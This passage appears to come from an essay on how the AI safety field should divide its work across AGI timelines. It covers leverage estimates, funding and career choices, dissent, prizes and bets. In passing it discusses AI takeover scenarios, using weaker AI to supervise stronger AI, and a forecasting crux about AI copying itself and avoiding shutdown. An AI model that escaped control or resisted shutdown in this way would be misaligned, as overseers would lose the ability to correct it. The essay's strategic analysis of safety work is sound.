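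People often argue that the early scenario offers the most leverage because it is neglected and dangerous. MacAskill and Taylor reply that the value of preventing an AI takeover also depends on how good the future would be without one, so they multiply the reduction in risk by the value of that future. Each of them estimates that value by multiplying four probabilities: that no tiny group seizes nearly all power, that no other catastrophe happens, that people with good enough values have influence, and that society doesn't go wrong in working out or combining those values.

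| AI research fully automated by | Value of the future without a takeover (Taylor) | Value of the future without a takeover (MacAskill) |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

A value of 1 would mean that one of the best possible futures was nearly certain. (Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which doesn't change the order.) The 2027 scenario scores lower than the 2035 one mainly because a few people could more easily seize power during a fast takeoff. The 2045 scenario scores lower than the 2035 one mainly because authoritarian governments, above all China's, would have more influence.

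On these figures, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well be able to do this. Funders probably can't, because new projects couldn't make good use of tens of billions of dollars by 2027. A community that grew by 10–25% a year, as effective altruism has, would also have two to six times the resources in 2035 that it had in 2027. MacAskill and Taylor conclude that work against takeover has the most leverage if AI research becomes fully automated in two to ten years, with direct work suited to the earlier part of that range and funding to the later part.

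Other work aims to improve the future if AI doesn't take over, for example by preventing coups that use AI. This work is wasted if AI does take over. MacAskill and Taylor think humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover when it has longer to prepare, so they tentatively recommend that people doing this work focus on timelines of more than ten years. They are unsure whether these people could achieve more on such timelines. The people doing the work would understand the problems better, but they might lose the influence the safety community now has through its close ties to the leading AI companies.

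MacAskill and Taylor don't put much weight on their numbers. They call the work a rough research note and some of their estimates "illegible guesses". They had expected the future to be most valuable on long timelines, and they say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put short timelines first. Their more lasting point is that leverage depends on how the rest of the future would go.

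MacAskill and Taylor also deliberately leave the probability of each scenario out of their estimates. If the 2027 scenario is twice as likely as the 2035 one, that outweighs the 2035 scenario's advantage of 1.3 to 1.5 times. Someone who thinks the 2027 scenario is by far the most likely could therefore accept all their estimates and still concentrate on that scenario.

### Why early scenarios might come first

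The case for concentrating on early AI predates the current shift towards short timelines. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years with work for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years away. Nearly everyone then thought the later period much more likely, but many other people would have time to work on safety if AI came late, while only those already working in 2015 or soon afterwards could prepare for AI that came early.

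He assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the total work on it. An extra year of work is then worth half as much if twice as much work will be done in total, which gives

value of early work / value of later work = (p₁ / p₂) × (n₁ / n₂) × (r₂ / r₁)

The first ratio compares the probabilities of early and late AI, the second compares how relevant today's work would be in each case, and the third compares the total work that each problem will have received by the time AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the median ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work on early AI was about three times as valuable as work on late AI, even though early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

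That model assumes that today's work doesn't attract more people to the field. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that the field grows in proportion to the work already done, so any extra work keeps producing more. Later AI then came out ahead by a factor of about one and a half. This fits the advice in Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* to build up a field and choose its direction first, and do most of the direct work afterwards.

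Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models. He took them as weak evidence that early AI deserved more attention, and he favoured separate efforts for early and late AI over a single strategy for both. But his colleagues' estimates varied enormously. One expected the late problem to receive only 1.4 times as much work as the early one. If that figure replaces 10 and the other estimates stay at their medians, even the first model favours later work, by about two to one.

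His early period ends in 2035, so it would include much of what people now call medium-timeline work. His argument doesn't reverse just because many people in AI safety now expect AGI soon and neglect late scenarios. He counts all the work that happens before AI arrives, including work by people who haven't yet joined the field. Even if nobody thought about 2045 today, people would still have almost two decades to start.

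Trevor Levin of the funder Coefficient Giving makes a more recent version of the argument in *Timelines to what?*. He asks when people will make the decisions that matter most for AI's effect on the world, and takes a rough answer from Ryan Greenblatt. He gives more weight to early decisions, which he expects to be more neglected and easier to plan for.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after adjusting for leverage |
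|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Levin applies this to someone considering a master's degree in 2027 and 2028 that would make them 40% more effective until 2036. Without adjusting for leverage, the degree scores slightly higher than starting work immediately, 63 points to 60 for decisions up to 2036. With the adjustment, the degree scores 61 and starting immediately scores 87. The result depends on the leverage figures, which Levin adapted from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question. He says the figures may be "totally wrong".

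Greenblatt gives another reason to concentrate on early scenarios in a reply on a forum copy of Ord's essay for Forethought. He expects work aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful if AGI arrives late, but work aimed at long timelines to be less useful if AGI arrives early. This seems right for some technical research but is less convincing for political work, since an alliance with today's leaders may be worth little in 2040.

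### A worked example

Suppose a field has 100 researchers who all give AGI a 70% chance of arriving within ten years and a 30% chance of arriving later. Each researcher works on one of the two cases. If x is the share who work on the early case, the field's expected result is

p₁L₁ · f(x) + p₂L₂ · f(1 − x)

where p is the probability of each case, L is its leverage and f describes how results grow as more people join. If results grow with the logarithm of effort, as Cotton-Barratt assumed, the best shares are proportional to pL. If they grow with its square root, the best shares are proportional to (pL)², because returns diminish more slowly and the field can afford to concentrate more.

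| Leverage of long-timeline work, compared with short | Best share for long timelines, logarithmic returns | Best share for long timelines, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 13% | 2% |
| Equal | 30% | 16% |
| 1.5 times | 39% | 29% |

The best share ranges from 2% to 39% across the table, even though the probabilities are the same throughout. People who agree completely about when AGI will arrive can therefore reasonably disagree about how many researchers should prepare for a late arrival.

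Small mistakes in the split don't matter much. With square-root returns and equal leverage, putting 30% of researchers on the late case instead of the ideal 16% lowers the expected result by only 1.5%, while putting nobody on it lowers the result by 8%. As in Kitcher's simpler model, the field gets most of the benefit from having some people on the less likely case.

This calculation assumes that no one else will join the field. If AGI arrives late, new researchers will join and can work on the late case. With logarithmic returns and equal leverage, the late case should receive 30% of all the work, including theirs. If newcomers will do as much work on it as 43 of today's researchers, they will supply that 30% by themselves, and all 100 current researchers should prepare for early AGI. A growing field could easily add that many people over ten years.

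So a 30% chance of long timelines justifies putting anyone on long-timeline work today only if newcomers couldn't do that work just as well later.

### Work that has to start early

Some work has to start early because its steps must happen in order. A student needs years of training before she can train others, and a politician usually wins a local office before a national one. MacAskill and Taylor's examples include supporting candidates for state office, reaching out to school and university students, and building a community of AI safety researchers in China. If any of this work started fifteen years late, in 2040, hiring ten times as many people wouldn't make up for the delay.

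The researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues for long-term safety research. He suspects that AGI still requires important ideas that people must discover one after another, so he doesn't think it especially likely to come very soon. He also thinks that making AI safe is too hard to do within five years. He therefore wants most people working on it to be open to ideas that may take twenty years to become useful. He suggests that people who could do nothing about AGI in five years should work on something that would help in twenty or fifty.

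Benson-Tilsen also explains how a field could neglect such work even if its shared forecast were exactly right. If every funder supports only the few projects that look best on that forecast, a project that would help in thirty years but not in ten gets no money. Researchers then stop proposing slow projects, and funders, seeing no good ones, conclude they aren't missing much. Kitcher's chemists made the same mistake of all backing the option that looked best when they all chose X-rays.

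Delaney's *What timelines to act on* includes two considerations that point in opposite directions, depending on how likely disaster is. Someone who thinks AI will probably turn out fine may expect most of the remaining danger to come from unusually early AGI, and should work on that. Someone who thinks early AGI almost certainly means disaster may see little chance of preventing it, and should prepare for the late scenarios in which people could still succeed. A pessimist could therefore have good reason to do long-timeline work while expecting AGI very soon.

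AI might also finish slow research that people begin now. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a forum post from April 2025, argues that even a hopelessly incomplete line of research could be useful, because people could ask future AI systems to continue it. Without such a starting point, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to investigate. The argument concerns theoretical subjects such as decision theory, which might take human researchers decades to turn into practical methods.

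If this is right, a researcher who expects AGI in 2028 has a reason to do work that would normally pay off in 2050. But commenters on the post raised several problems:

- AI companies will control most of the computing power and may not spend it on a subject their leaders don't respect.
- The AI doing the research may not be trustworthy, which is the problem the research was supposed to solve.
- Time spent on distant theory is time taken from the systems companies are about to release. One commenter thought that short timelines cut the value of such research by a factor of about ten.
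- People who already enjoy this kind of research have an obvious motive to believe the argument.

AI's progress in mathematics since the post appeared makes it more plausible that AI could take over an unfinished theory. But much of the theory of AI safety is closer to philosophy than to mathematics, where people can check a proof, and METR found that models were still poor judges of philosophical arguments. The most useful preparation may be to state the problems precisely and work out how to recognise a correct answer, and human researchers could do some of that in two years.

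### Work that needs a slow takeoff

A slow takeoff helps different projects. A doctoral programme that begins in 2027 needs AGI to arrive late, but it gains little if AGI arrives in 2028 and then takes five years to become superintelligent. Other work needs exactly those five years:

- **Paying AI systems to do safety research.** MacAskill and Taylor think this could absorb far more money than hiring people, but it requires a long period in which AI is about as capable as human researchers and people can still control it.
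- **Using weaker AI to supervise stronger AI.** Developers can use models they trust to monitor and help train more capable ones. This works less well if each new model is far ahead of the last.
- **Laws and treaties that respond to warning signs.** Governments need enough time between the first serious warnings and the point at which they can no longer act.
- **Better tools for public decisions.** AI could help officials to understand problems and negotiate with each other, but only if governments adopt it before the most important decisions.
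- **Help for workers who lose their jobs.** Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, suggest that policy on jobs can respond to effects that economists have already observed. That is reasonable only if those effects appear gradually.

People with short timelines have more reason to do this work than to start a PhD. Someone who shares Scott Alexander's estimates of takeoff speed could expect AGI in 2028 and still prepare mainly for a takeoff lasting several years.

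Late AGI and a slow takeoff also tend to go together. MacAskill and Taylor point out that if each improvement in AI is hard to achieve, AGI will take longer to arrive and progress after it will be slower too. They also expect AI to automate software improvements before chip design and production, which are slower to speed up. An early takeoff is therefore more likely to rely on software alone and to be fast. So a project that needs both late AGI and a slow takeoff is more likely to get them than it would be if the two were unrelated.

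### Who should do it, and how much the field already does

Researchers with the same forecast still shouldn't all make the same choice. Delaney suggests that staff at leading AI companies and people in important government jobs should focus on very short timelines, while people still at school should focus on longer ones. A company employee can change how a model is tested next month, while a sixteen-year-old could be running a research group in 2045. He also thinks policy work inside AI companies can matter on very short timelines, American policy matters on nearly all timelines, and work in China and in middle-sized powers matters more on medium and long ones.

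For the field as a whole, Delaney leans towards planning for AI that arrives somewhat early, at about the 30th percentile of a person's forecast, which would be around 2033 on Ord's forecast. He admits that this is very simplistic and that people should consider the effects of their work across all timelines.

Some safety work is useful no matter when AGI arrives. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats a wide range of timelines as plausible, including very powerful AI before 2030. It therefore recommends an "anytime" approach to safety, which developers could put in place quickly if timelines turned out to be short. A company could keep such a plan ready while its researchers worked on better methods for later.

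A field can also change its mix of work as evidence arrives. Delaney notes that moving from short-timeline work to long-timeline work is usually easier than the reverse, because a late AGI leaves time to make new plans. Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on signs that would lead planners to reconsider long timelines, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

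Such signs need a precise measurement. The 87 hours estimated for Mythos Preview in early 2026 is already about two working weeks, but Naam's figures for ordinary work are far lower. The first sign might therefore have already appeared by one measure and be years away by another.

Nobody seems to have measured how the field divides its people or money between timelines. Ord thinks that governments and academics do too little to prepare for early AI, but that AI safety specialists may have gone beyond sensible hedging and begun betting on it. He isn't sure, because it is hard to know the full portfolio. Levin suspects that the field may be fairly close to his leverage-adjusted split, and Delaney only suggests that somebody could study the question.

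Michael Dickens reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Ord in a review of AI safety that the research organisation Rethink Priorities commissioned. He thinks that much current work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away, and that the field does too little work suited to short timelines, such as drafting laws and talking to policymakers. He cites an estimate from LinkedIn data that three times as many people research AI governance as advocate for particular policies. But he hasn't seriously tried to estimate how much work suits each timeline, and the LinkedIn figure doesn't sort people that way.

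Ord and Dickens may be classifying the same projects differently. A researcher who writes a report on AI regulation may expect AGI in 2029 and consider the report urgent. Dickens would probably count it as long-timeline work, because he expects policy research to need 10 to 20 years to produce a consensus that governments can act on. A useful survey would therefore have to ask researchers both when they expect AGI and when they expect their work to make a difference.

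## How could the field keep dissenters, and when would they do harm?

A survey of AI safety researchers would miss people who stayed out of the field because they expect AGI late. Someone who thinks AGI is forty years away can reasonably work on malaria or climate policy and leave AI to the next generation. The field could therefore have few members with long timelines even if nobody silences them.

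Suppose 1,000 young researchers are choosing a career, and half of them expect AGI within ten years. If 10% of that half go into AI safety, but only 2% of the other half do, the field gains 60 people, 50 of whom expect AGI within ten years. A newcomer who sees that 83% of her colleagues expect AGI soon may take this as evidence that AGI is near, although opinion among the original 1,000 was evenly split. If she then shortens her own timeline, the next newcomer will see a larger majority.

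Forecasters with long timelines also wait longer for any credit. Science rewards people for being first to discover something, but a year without AGI gives forecasters no discovery to claim. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2028 could be famous in two years, while one who expects it in 2050 might have to wait decades.

### Who joins, and who pays them

There is little direct evidence on how strong this selection is. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe an imagined but typical entrant to the field, a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and online forums, chooses a career that might reduce the risk, and takes a job at an AI company. They argue that forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions hold the community together and reinforce its ideas.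 A student who found the argument unconvincing or not urgent would probably drop out early, but the study doesn't count the people who left. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats the study as a warning of "epistemic monoculture" and proposes that safety researchers publish their evidence in a form outsiders can check.

Money and friendship may add to the pressure. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. Many of the field's researchers and funders live and work in a few buildings in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and some live with or date each other. Someone who disagrees with a major funder may therefore also be disagreeing with a housemate. Dissent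 could plausibly put grants and friendships at risk, but Transformer gives no example of anyone losing either for predicting that AGI will arrive late.

Belief in short timelines can also cut the field off from outside critics. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. Academics who might have disagreed then have less to read and respond to.

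But the field is less uniform than this suggests. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts and found more opposition to the standard views than expected. Some interviewees criticised the community for being insular and lacking independent thought.

### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

One way to get dissenting arguments is to pay outsiders for them. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for arguments that changed its forecasts. Nick Beckstead, who announced the prizes, said the fund gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043. It would pay $500,000 for an analysis that moved this figure to 10% or 45%, and $1.5 million for one that moved it below 3% or above 75%. It also offered $200,000 for the best critique of its position, even if the critique didn't change its probabilities. If a jury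 of superforecasters thought an entrant deserved a large prize and the fund refused to award it, the fund would still pay the entrant at least $200,000.

FTX went bankrupt in November, before the contest closed. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid. So nobody learned whether offering $1.5 million would produce an argument that persuaded the staff to change their estimates. An argument for an earlier date would have been more valuable than one for a later date, since 20% by 2043 now looks very cautious. A contest that paid only for arguments in favour of long timelines would have excluded it.

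Open Philanthropy ran a smaller successor in 2023, with $225,000 for six essays on the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance that AGI would cause an existential catastrophe. It told entrants that its judges' estimates for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Two-thirds of an essay's score depended on whether it changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on whether it clarified the concepts.

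*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports that the contest attracted 135 entries. Only one of the six winners was mainly about when AGI would arrive. That entry argued that people who expect AI to make them very rich, or kill them, have less reason to save, so interest rates should be high if investors expect such AI soon. Since rates were low, either investors were wrong or AGI wasn't close. Several readers replied that investors had obviously not thought about AGI at all. Matthew Barnett thought it was useful to check this, but he doubted the prediction about interest rates, because excitement about AI could also lead people to invest more, which would push rates down.

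Ted Sanders's essay, listed on the EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* page, made the boldest argument for a late date but won nothing. Its title gave transformative AGI less than a 1% chance by 2043. Sanders was disappointed that the judges seemed more interested in the risk than in the date. When someone asked how far the winners had changed the judges' minds, Schukraft replied that the winners hadn't collectively moved the judges "a ton". Mowshowitz worried that most of the effort would go to waste because the organisers hadn't explained which arguments they had found useful and which they had rejected.

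A prize like this rewards people for persuading a particular set of judges, rather than for being right when most others are wrong, the incentive Mann and Helbing found so effective in their model. Its advantage is that it pays out long before 2043.

The contest's organisers seem to have valued a different kind of challenge more. They gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters were much less worried about AI than experts were. The organisers called the results the best recent challenge to their views. Open Philanthropy had already recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research.

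### Eight weeks of argument

Part of that research was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the project, which ran in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the subject. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by Open Philanthropy's staff and other effective altruists. This fits the idea that worried experts are easier to find in the field than unworried ones, although the organisers chose people for their views on catastrophe, not on timelines.

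| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics' arguments may not fully explain the concerned group's fall from 25% to 20%. Six of its members had lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

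The last two rows of the table show that the groups agreed about whether something like AGI would arrive this century but disagreed by 405 years about when it would start running the world. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. They started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Much of this disagreement is about takeoff speed, which a debate about AGI's arrival date would hardly have addressed.

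Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Near-term economic effects were not a strong crux. Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. A dissenter whom colleagues regard as a peer may therefore have more influence than an outsider with the same argument.

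The earlier tournament had a similar result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

Academic researchers seem to have done somewhat better. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, and 29 replied. Those who replied had rarely abandoned their original theory, but they often came away understanding the problem in a more nuanced way. One scholar said people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, so the typical attempt probably goes less well. These scholars could also run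 an experiment together and look at the result, which people arguing about 2100 can't do.

### Bets

Dissenters can show that they mean what they say by making bets, which events can later settle. In April 2022 a forum post gave more than a 30% chance that extremely dangerous AI was three to seven years away, and urged leaders of effective altruism to "pull the short-timelines fire alarm". In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 at even odds that AI would pass no more than one of seven milestones by the start of 2026. The milestones included a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a training run on a billion dollars' worth of hardware, and a robot that could wash the dishes and put them away.

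The person who wrote the fire-alarm post took the bet and withdrew the post, mainly because it had not been constructive. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, both more than two years early. The challenge had therefore helped persuade the writer to withdraw a warning that came to look better over time.

After losing the bet, Barnett shortened his timelines, but Besiroglu still expected AGI to take about three decades when Patel interviewed him and Erdil in 2025. Losing a bet on benchmarks didn't necessarily give Besiroglu reason to change his forecast, because, as Barnett had pointed out soon after making the offer, AI could do well on a handful of benchmarks long before it transformed the economy. Barnett later decided that the milestones had been badly chosen, since a score of 80% on one of the tests wouldn't have shown much competence at anything.

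Another problem with betting on disaster is that the winner may not be alive to collect. Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan avoided this by having Caplan pay at the start. Yudkowsky will repay him with a profit if the world still exists on January 1, 2030.

In the largest recent bet, made in August 2026, Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that real American GDP per person won't grow by at least 15% in any single year before 2034. Will MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 that it will. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) measures growth from the previous peak, so recovery from a recession doesn't count, and excludes AI systems from the population. At these odds, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. Someone who puts the chance at 25% and someone who puts it at 15% could therefore take opposite sides, so the bet needn't reflect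 a deep disagreement. Money would also be worth less to MacAskill's side if they won, because the world would suddenly be much richer, which makes betting on fast growth less attractive than the odds suggest.

Neither side has to concede anything until early 2034 unless explosive growth occurs first, which is too late to help anyone decide what to work on in 2027.

### Jobs for people who disagree

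An employer can support dissenters for longer than a prize or a bet, which covers only one argument. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, employed several people with long timelines for years, and Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil developed much of their shared outlook there. They expected AGI to arrive late, with a slow takeoff and eventually explosive growth, and they worried less than most safety researchers about losing control of AI. Researchers whose colleagues share their assumptions don't have to keep defending them, so they have time to work out the implications. The results included Erdil's case for multi-decade timelines, one of the most detailed from anyone in or near the field.

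But all three left Epoch to found the automation start-up Mechanize. For someone who expects AGI late and thinks it will probably go well, building AI can look more useful than making it safe. Their critics in AI safety suspected instead that they believed in long timelines because they wanted to build AI. Either way, the field lost some of its best-informed dissenters, even though they had been paid to disagree.

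An employee whose job depends on holding a particular view loses it by changing her mind. A funder could avoid this by paying for work on a question instead, such as what would hold AI back until 2045 and what the world would look like in 2035 in that case. A researcher who decided halfway through that AGI was coming in 2029 could still finish the project. The AI Futures Project does something similar on a small scale. Its *About Us* page offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative to its AI 2027 scenario, and the writer doesn't have to believe the alternative. The team will also pay at least $250 for an argument that changes its mind on an important forecast.

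Sums like these pay for a few weeks' work. Kitcher's less promising method needed people to work on it for years, and it is hard to see why anyone would do that for a theory they thought was probably false. In *Rational Endorsement* (2018), the philosopher Will Fleisher offers an answer. Endorsing a theory, as he describes it, is a stronger commitment than pursuing it but doesn't require believing it. A researcher who endorses a theory asserts and defends it in debates within her field, uses it as a premise, plans her research around it and doesn't drop it at the first setback.

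Fleisher argues that only evidence that a theory is true can justify believing it, but that a researcher can also endorse a theory because inquiry goes better when somebody does. For example, too few people may be working on it. A chemist who thinks X-rays are the better method can therefore endorse model-building without being irrational or dishonest.

An AGI researcher who gives a slow takeoff a 25% chance could build her career on working out how one would happen. She would argue for it at workshops and look for the best replies to METR's data. If a minister asked her how long the country had to prepare, she would have to give her actual probabilities, because her commitment to a slow takeoff belongs in debates among researchers who understand it. If her estimate fell to 2%, endorsing a slow takeoff would probably no longer benefit the field enough to justify years of her time.

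It isn't clear how colleagues would react to someone who openly endorses a forecast she doubts. Nemeth found that people responded less well to devil's advocates than to sincere dissenters, and colleagues might respond to her the same way. But she would have years of work to show them, which none of Nemeth's devil's advocates had.

### When doubt does damage

Not every dissenter improves a field. Tobacco companies paid for research that questioned whether smoking causes cancer, mainly to delay regulation. In *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt* (2015), the philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argue that similar campaigns have slowed climate science, because researchers have to spend time answering poor objections and may become afraid to state their conclusions plainly. They propose that dissent from a hypothesis is harmful to inquiry when four conditions hold together:

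- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research violates established standards.
- The dissenters are unwilling to accept risks to producers, such as needless regulation, and accept risks to the public instead.
- Those two kinds of risk fall mostly on different people.

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann reply in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that nobody can apply tests like these reliably. Scientists disagree about the proper standards, and good dissenters sometimes attack the standards themselves. People with different values also disagree about which consequences are severe and which risks are acceptable. A community that used such tests to exclude bad dissenters would probably exclude some good ones too. De Melo-Martín and Intemann would rather make scientific institutions more trustworthy and openly acknowledge that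 many policy disputes are really about values.

In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum warned that AI companies could promote doubt about superintelligence to protect their profits and avoid regulation, as tobacco companies did with doubt about the harms of smoking. He thought most doubt about superintelligence was honest at the time, but he expected such a campaign to work well because the subject is so uncertain and there are so many real sceptics to quote.

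Suppose an AI company paid for reports that superintelligence was at least fifty years away, in order to defeat a safety law. If superintelligence was close, the consequences could be terrible, the company would be protecting itself at the public's expense, and most of the people at risk would not be its shareholders. Three of the four conditions would hold. But the same three might apply to almost anyone who argued against an expensive safety law on the ground that AGI is far off. The judgment would then depend on the fourth condition, that the research violates established standards, and AGI forecasting has hardly any. Economists and people who extrapolate METR's task lengths don't agree on what counts as good evidence. De Melo-Martín and Intemann's objection is therefore especially strong in AGI forecasting.

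Erdil's work would pass any reasonable standard, since he published his reasoning and called some of his own arguments weak. But a lobbyist could still misuse it by quoting his median of 2040 and leaving out his 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, which is only about two years away. Long-timeline forecasters can make this harder by always giving the chance of early AGI next to the median.

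Baum's prediction about the companies has so far come only partly true. The heads of several leading AI companies publicly predict that AGI will arrive early, which helps them raise money. Transformer accuses the companies of using talk of catastrophe to present themselves as the responsible people to build the technology. However, a former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. A financial motive can therefore distort forecasts in either direction, but it doesn't prove that a forecast is wrong.

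Dissenters can do more direct harm by acting alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* is about cases where any one member of a group can take a step that affects everybody. Suppose ten researchers each know how to speed up AI development, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that AGI is too far away for this to matter. If they judge independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one will go ahead. A researcher in that position should take her colleagues' disagreement as a warning that she may be wrong. This is a good reason to hold back from an irreversible action, but she can still share her forecast, since her colleagues can always reject it.

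### Too late, or too early

Biddle and Leuschner's conditions are designed to identify people who put the public at risk to protect an industry. They would rarely apply to someone who raised a false alarm, because that person errs on the side of protecting the public. But if the field announces an early date for AGI and is wrong, people may ignore its next warning.

The AI Futures Project has already experienced a mild form of this. In 2025 it moved its forecasts to later dates, and news reports treated the change as a retreat from AI 2027. In January 2026 it published a post correcting common misunderstandings about what it had predicted. By April it was moving its dates earlier again, and it reminded readers that it had promised to update in both directions. Many people remember only one year from a forecast, without the probabilities around it.

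The fire-alarm post of 2022 argued that crying wolf wasn't a real danger, because even if AI had not taken off three years later, its effects would be so obvious that nobody would blame the people who had warned about it. That was broadly right about 2025. A missed date does little harm to trust when AI has visibly improved in the meantime. It would do much more harm if progress stalled for ten years, a possibility that long-timeline forecasters have in mind.

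A simple calculation shows how the two errors compare. Let p be the chance of early AGI, and count the loss from meeting AGI unprepared as 1. Suppose that a public campaign built around an early date would prevent that loss if AGI did come early. If the date passed, the campaign would have wasted money worth w, and the damage to the field's reputation would make later preparation less effective, at a cost of t. The campaign is worthwhile if

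p > (1 − p) × (w + t)

If the wasted money counts as a loss of 0.05 and the lost trust as 0.25, early AGI has to be at least 23% likely to justify preparing for it. If the field could prepare just as well without staking its reputation on a date, the lost trust would be zero and a 5% chance would be enough.

These numbers are invented, but the gap between the two thresholds matters for people like Erdil. Someone who gives early AGI a 20% chance should help pay for emergency plans, security and tests of new models, but object to a campaign telling the public that AGI will arrive in 2028. Colleagues might mistake this for complacency, although it follows from taking both errors seriously. Some preparation can't be done quietly, because a government won't pass a strict law without giving the public a reason. In that case the field could argue from the probability, as people do about floods and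 pandemics, and let its members disagree openly about the year. If 2028 then passed without AGI, the public would remember that the field had debated the date and hadn't promised AGI by then.
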